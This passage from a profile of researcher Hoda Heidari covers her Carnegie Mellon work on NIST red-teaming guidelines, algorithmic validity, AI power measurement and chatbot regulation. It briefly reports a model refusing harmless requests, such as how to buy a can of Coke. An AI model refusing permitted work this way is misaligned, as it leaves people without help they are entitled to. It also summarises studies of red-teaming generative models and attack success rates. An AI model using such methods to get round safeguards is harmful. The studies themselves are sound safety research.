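While Heidari was co-leader, the initiative worked closely with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2023, NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines for managing the risks of AI systems as organisations design, develop, use and evaluate them. The guidelines are general, so each organisation has to work out how to apply them to its own system. Heidari, Forlizzi and Ghani organised a workshop on that problem in July 2023.

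The workshop brought together government officials, company leaders and university researchers. Elham Tabassi, then chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, spoke there. Afterwards, the Block Center offered faculty teams seed funding for research ideas that came out of the meeting. Heidari said in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk* that the money was for projects that would focus on particular uses of AI and apply the framework to risks such as bias, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. She called outside partnerships "extremely important" because they bring research closer to the needs of people who work with these systems.

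The second workshop, in late February 2024, was narrower and dealt with red-teaming, the practice of deliberately probing a system for flaws and harmful behaviour, which AI researchers adopted from security. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming generative AI, which produces text or images. The deadline was 26 July 2024, according to Carnegie Mellon's event page. The Block Center and the K&L Gates Initiative invited experts from universities, companies and government to help with the guidelines.

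Heidari was one of the workshop's organisers. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI*, she said guidelines were needed because companies and regulators were relying on red-teaming as a main safeguard, although there was no agreement on what it meant or how to do it. At the workshop she supported this with her group's analysis of six recent exercises in the technology industry, which differed in almost every respect, from the make-up of the team to how much the company published.

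She then proposed questions that any guidelines should require organisers to answer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the white paper that followed in March, lists them by stage.

| Stage | Questions to settle |
|---|---|
| Before | Is the team testing the model alone or the whole system around it, in which version, and with which safeguards? Who is the imagined attacker? What flaw is the team looking for, and what would count as success? Who is on the team, and why? |
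| During | How much time and computing power do the testers have, and would a real attacker have the same? What instructions do they receive? What access to the model do they have? Which methods and AI tools may they use? |
| After | Who can read the findings, and who can verify them? Did the exercise succeed by the standard set beforehand? Will a "blue team" propose fixes? |

Red-teaming instructions can steer testers towards some problems and away from others. Heidari warned that a vague target, such as "harmful" behaviour in general, can lead testers to the risks that are easiest to explore, even though it is meant to encourage them to explore widely. If the organisers don't define success beforehand, they can present almost any result as reassuring. She also argued that red-teaming should not replace a full programme of risk management.

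Three panels followed, on research, industry practice, and law and policy. Researchers on the first panel wanted testers to treat a language model as one part of a larger piece of software, and raised the distress that extreme material can cause testers. On the industry panel, one speaker asked for legislation to standardise testing. Heidari chaired the policy panel, with speakers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon. They discussed an organisation for reporting AI flaws, modelled on the emergency response teams that handle reports of software security holes, and the need to settle who is responsible when one company builds a model and another adapts it. They also noted that strict European rules could influence developers elsewhere, since a company that wants to sell worldwide has to meet them.

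The white paper ends with five points: the field needs a working definition of red-teaming, it needs shared standards, the make-up of the team matters, tests should cover whole systems, and markets and regulation will affect how companies carry out red-teaming. The first two mostly restate the reason for holding the workshop. Heidari's questions are more useful because an organiser could apply them to a planned exercise straight away.

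### Grants and research centres

ExpertFile lists three grants with amounts, which add up to $950,000.

| Year | Funder | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | US National Science Foundation (NSF), with Amazon | Fair AI in education, criminal justice, and health and human services | $600,000 |
| 2021 | CyLab | How fairness measures and methods affect trust in machine learning | $50,000 |
| 2022 | PwC, the accounting and consulting firm | AI systems that stay reliable and fair as conditions change | $300,000 |

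In 2021 she also received a faculty award from J.P. Morgan and a research award from Facebook. The Facebook award was for building a tool to study how well fairness algorithms handle specific types of bias.

The NSF grant came from a joint programme with Amazon on fairness in AI. Spice's *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (2021) reported that Carnegie Mellon teams won three of the eleven projects NSF announced that year. Heidari led researchers from the Machine Learning Department and Heinz College. Their task was to translate the fairness goals of public policy into measures a computer can use, according to CMKL University's *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (2021). They would look for sources of unfairness at every stage, from data collection to the evaluation of the finished tool, whereas Heidari's earlier papers had mostly compared final predictions.

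Some of this money comes from companies that build or use the kinds of system she studies. According to NSF, Amazon partly funded the programme behind the largest grant but had no role in choosing the projects.

AI-SDM, the NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making, is much larger, with $20 million committed by NSF over five years. Carnegie Mellon leads the institute, and Aarti Singh of the Machine Learning Department is its director. Aupperlee and Kish, in *CMU Leads NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making*, describe its purpose as helping emergency managers and public health officials make decisions, such as where to send supplies after a disaster. Some of the research is on how to find out what different people value and combine their preferences into a group decision, a problem close to Heidari's own work. She is senior personnel, meaning a named researcher on the project.

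On 24 September 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million to set up the AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC). The centre develops ways to measure whether AI systems are reliable, safe, secure and fair, and tests them with partners in fields such as finance and education. In its announcement, the university cited the Block Center's earlier work with NIST on the risk framework and red-teaming, the subjects of the two workshops.

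The grant's plans include a catalogue of threats against large language models, a standard set of attacks for testing new models, and ways to stop models from revealing confidential text they have memorised. HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, last updated in 2024, lists 1 October 2026 as the end of the award. The centre has continued past that date. Later that October, Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft Research held a two-day AIMSEC workshop on how to evaluate AI agents.

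Heidari is one of 27 affiliated faculty members at AIMSEC. Carnegie Mellon University lists her expertise there as red-teaming, risk assessment and the evaluation of AI systems, but does not mention fairness. The centre's 2025 publications include a report she wrote with colleagues on what AI red-teaming can learn from the older practice of red-teaming in computer security.

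## Research and public views at Carnegie Mellon on testing and governing AI

At ETH Zurich and Cornell, Heidari mostly studied whether algorithms treat people fairly. At Carnegie Mellon she has focused more on how to tell whether an AI system works and what harm it can do. She began with tools that score defendants or families and moved on to general-purpose AI, such as large language models.

### Predicting the right thing

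In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) borrow the idea of validity from psychology and other social sciences. A model is valid if it closely reflects what its designer means to measure. Heidari is one of the five authors, all at Carnegie Mellon. The paper appeared in 2023 at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning and is probably the paper that won her a prize there.

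An accurate model can still fail this test. Designers of criminal risk tools want to predict crime, but their data record arrests. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and the police arrest 15 of them in group A and 5 in group B. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would pass any test that compares error rates, because it would have no errors in either group. Measured against crime, however, it would miss 25% of the offenders in group A and 75% in group B, and it would make group A look three times as dangerous as group B.

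This problem affects Heidari's 2017 work, which counted new arrests as failures. Coston and colleagues call validity a prerequisite for fairness, because equal error rates mean little if the errors are measured against the wrong outcome. They give a similar example from health care, where some algorithms use medical costs as a stand-in for health. Black patients receive worse care because of racial bias, so these algorithms underestimate how ill they are.

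The data may also come from an unrepresentative group of people. Courts observe rearrests only among defendants they release, and lenders observe defaults only on loans they approve. Coston and colleagues cite an analysis of police stops in New York in which error rates were equal among the people stopped but differed among the city's residents as a whole.

Another difficulty is that decisions change outcomes. When someone reports possible child neglect to a hotline, a call worker decides whether the agency should investigate. If an investigation brings the family help and the child does well, the records show a good outcome. A model trained on those records may rate similar families as low risk and recommend against investigating them, even though they benefit from help. Seeing only the result of the chosen option is called "bandit feedback", after the bandit problems Heidari worked on as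 a doctoral student.

Coston and colleagues outline questions for an organisation to discuss before it builds a model. For one of them, the organisation considers what it would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future, then compares that question with the data it has. A child welfare agency might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. A repeat call to the hotline is a poor substitute for that outcome, since children can suffer without anyone calling, and people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour whatever the true risk. The organisation also discusses whether the inputs are plausibly connected to the outcome, whether the people in the data resemble those the model will score, and what it expects to gain.

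Coston and colleagues chose open questions because checklists tend to be written on the assumption that the model will go ahead. A team working through a checklist checks that it has done everything required before launch, and may never ask whether a model is suitable at all. But the questions are only an outline, which practitioners had not yet tried, and good answers may be hard to find. For example, a screening tool in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, predicted whether a child would be removed from home. Its developers defended this choice by showing that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries. That is useful evidence, but Coston and colleagues warn in general terms that a second measure can share the flaws of the first.

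### What early red-teaming tested

Red-teaming has a similar weakness when the organisers don't decide what they are looking for. Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha, Wesley Deng, Zack Lipton and Heidari reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024). Security theatre means precautions that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Heidari presented the paper's analysis of the six exercises at the 2024 workshop for NIST.

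The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Newer models have since replaced them all, so the review is now mainly a record of how companies tested the first widely used chatbots.

| Aspect | How the exercises differed |
|---|---|
| Testers | Selected experts, crowdworkers or conference visitors, or other language models |
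| Time | About 30 to 50 minutes per task for crowdsourced testers; six to seven months of testing before release in two cases |
| Target | From national security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general |
| Access | Usually the same as an outside customer's; some experts also received versions without safeguards |
| Published results | Examples of harmful output in three of the six cases, including one full set of 38,961 attacks |

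These choices affected what the testers found. Crowdworkers with little time kept returning to areas where harmful output was easy to produce, so problems that were harder to trigger could go untested. Experts explored their subjects in more depth, but someone had to decide which subjects needed an expert. Testing with language models relied on existing collections of offensive text, which cover only some kinds of offence.

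All six red-teaming exercises found problems, but none led the company to withhold the model. The companies often gave few details of their fixes, and none published the full cost of the exercise. The paper's best evidence for continuing to red-team is that every exercise uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

Feffer and his co-authors sorted the 104 papers by type of risk. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what counts as harmful, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if they agree, as with leaks of private data. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive risks, 14 with both and two with neither. The researchers think dissentive risks have received too much attention, partly because efforts to reduce them can make models refuse harmless requests, as when one model would not explain how to buy a can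 of Coke.

Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum between dissentive and consentive, so the distinction is less clear than these counts suggest. The paper classes instructions for building a bomb as a dissentive risk because some people would accept them in some contexts. It classes insecure computer code as a consentive risk, although a teacher might well want an example of it.

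Disagreement about harm also raises the question of whose values a model should follow, which Heidari, Feffer and Lipton had examined in a 2023 paper, *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* The red-teaming review cites that paper when it warns that attempts to align AI with human values may reflect only the norms of one group, typically the majority.

Feffer and colleagues direct the charge of security theatre more narrowly than their subtitle implies, at people who present red-teaming, as publicly defined, as an answer to every possible risk. They accept that companies may do more in private, and they recommend using red-teaming alongside audits and other assessments. Unlike the version Heidari presented at the workshop, their list of questions for organisers also covers why the team chose one flaw over others, how much risk is acceptable, whether another team could repeat the exercise,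 and who is responsible for fixing the problems.

Defenders of red-teaming agree with much of this. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the practice as fundamental to understanding what AI systems can do and whether they pose safety or security risks, but acknowledges that evaluation methods have not kept up with AI. The two sides differ mainly over how much reassurance an exercise can offer in the meantime. Heidari and her co-authors have the better argument on that point, because testers who find no flaws may only have run out of time.

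### Lessons from computer security

Heidari next looked at how cyber red-teaming, an older field, handles the same difficulties. On 16 July 2025 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon that works for the US Department of Defense, published *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* AIMSEC's *Publications* page lists Heidari and six co-authors for the paper. Five of them wrote a position paper with her and Steven Wu that September.

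Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of security red-teaming. They rely on a systematic review, probably the July report, of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported a planning stage with the system's owner or a scan of the surrounding software for weaknesses. Real products combine models with a lot of ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest.

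The authors want AI teams to adopt several habits from security:

- **Threat models.** The team specifies a realistic attacker, with particular goals and resources, and concentrates on the most serious risks. Much research on getting chatbots to reveal forbidden information never checks whether a web search would reveal it too.
- **Rules of engagement.** The team and the system's owner agree in advance on the scope, the limits, legal protection for the testers and what they may publish.
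- **Coordinated disclosure.** Testers report a flaw privately to everyone affected and allow time for repairs before publishing. OpenAI fixed one flaw that exposed training data, but Google later released models with the same flaw.
- **Shared tools.** Security testers have well-maintained software suites, while many AI tools are research code that nobody keeps up to date.

Security teams also have to learn that many well-known flaws in AI models have no known fix, whereas a programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code. Researchers have spent over a decade trying to stop altered images from fooling classifiers and have made little progress. Sinha and colleagues point out that security engineers have faced this problem before, for example with Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Engineers handle such flaws by blocking known attacks and surrounding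 the weak part with other protections. Sinha and colleagues recommend designing AI products in the same way, so that their safety doesn't depend on the model behaving perfectly. They also advise teams to consult psychologists about harms to mental health and to protect testers from distressing material.

Some researchers would prefer separate institutions for AI flaws, and fear that security practice will impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or in the software. This argument works well for theft and sabotage, but less well when there is no attacker, as when a chatbot gives bad advice to a distressed person who asked in good faith. Sinha and colleagues count such harms among the risks of AI, but it's unclear how much a method based on imitating attackers can do about them.

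### How instructions shape the findings

Heidari warned at the 2024 workshop that instructions can steer testers. She and her colleagues later measured this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). They compared it to the framing effect in psychology, in which people respond differently to the same problem depending on its wording.

They began with 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, the range of risks, and whether they defined harm. Some were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others were more than 500 words long.

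For the experiment, the team took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The least detailed versions named only the general kind of harm, the middle ones named a subcategory, and the most detailed added a specific example.

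An AI tester then produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. The tester and its method stayed the same. After removing failed responses, the team had 20,812 results, which another AI model scored for harmfulness. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
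| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The dip at medium detail is an average of quite different patterns. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. It recovered only for psychological harm, from 16.0% at medium detail to 22.7% at high detail. The paper suggests that a specific target raises success when it focuses the search, but lowers it when the model has strong safeguards on that subject or the target is too narrow.

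The kind of harm testers were told to look for mattered nearly as much as which of these models they tested. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm by about 1.24. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 21% and 20%, respectively. The main patterns appeared again when the team used a more advanced commercial model, first as the tester and then as the target.

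The evidence is stronger for some features than for others. The team controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail, but whether instructions included examples or definitions depended on which of the five original documents they came from. Comparing instructions with and without examples therefore means comparing a few documents that also differ in other ways. The result for definitions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the statistical model explains about a tenth of the variation in attack success. The experiment also had no human testers, and the team says that simulations cannot replace studies with people.

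Even so, the advice that organisers publish their instructions, or at least describe them, is sensible, because a success rate is hard to interpret without them. If an exercise finds few harms of a certain kind, the instructions may be part of the reason. Feffer and colleagues add that even with automation, people still decide the framing and someone has to read the results. Their own review exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. Four of the nine authors work at Google, which also helped fund the study.

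### Power, participation and chatbot rules

Heidari's public comments on policy often concern who takes part in decisions and whether a rule can work in practice. At an event on AI in city government, probably in 2022, she said that efforts to involve the public in designing AI were "limited in scope". In remarks on Carnegie Mellon's expert page, she said that designers often ask for input from communities they have no relationship with, and that the first task was to build those relationships.

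In 2025 Heidari approached the same concern on a larger scale in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. She wrote it with Rachel Kim and Blaine Kuehnert of Carnegie Mellon, the philosopher Seth Lazar, and Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society. They propose regularly measuring who holds power over AI. They consider it essential to find bias in individual models, but warn that people who look only at such bias may overlook how AI concentrates power across society.

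They start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The index would consider an actor's resources, its means of using them, which behaviour of others it can affect, and how strongly. One argument for it is democratic, since citizens need to see where power lies before they can hold anyone to account. The other is practical, since the Human Development Index helped widen economic policy beyond income and growth, and they hope for a similar effect on debates about AI.

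The index has not been built yet. A standard handbook describes ten steps for building one, and *The AI Power Disparity Index* concentrates on the first, the theory. For the next stage, the paper recommends the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see summaries of the group's answers in between. Anonymity should stop the most prominent people from dominating. However, the experts would include technology companies, so some of the actors being measured would help choose the measure. The simple figure that attracts policymakers is also in tension with the paper's warning that a single number is a poor measure of power.

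Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, also lists Heidari as a contributor.

Heidari has commented publicly on plans to regulate chatbots in Pennsylvania. In his February 2026 budget address, Governor Josh Shapiro asked the state legislature to require age verification and to make chatbots detect when children mention self-harm or violence. He also wanted to ban sexually explicit or violent content involving minors and to have chatbots frequently remind users that they are not talking to a human (Spotlight PA, 2026).

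"The devil is in the details," Heidari told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA, probably that same month. She thought everyone could agree on the broad goals, but that it was still unclear whether some of them were attainable. For detecting talk of self-harm, for example, lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a mention, how many mentions a chatbot may miss, and who checks.

A month after the address, the state Senate passed a bill on chatbot safeguards with one vote against, according to WESA (2026), and sent it to a House committee. In May, Pennsylvania still had no such law, though its medical board was using existing law against the chatbot company Character.AI.
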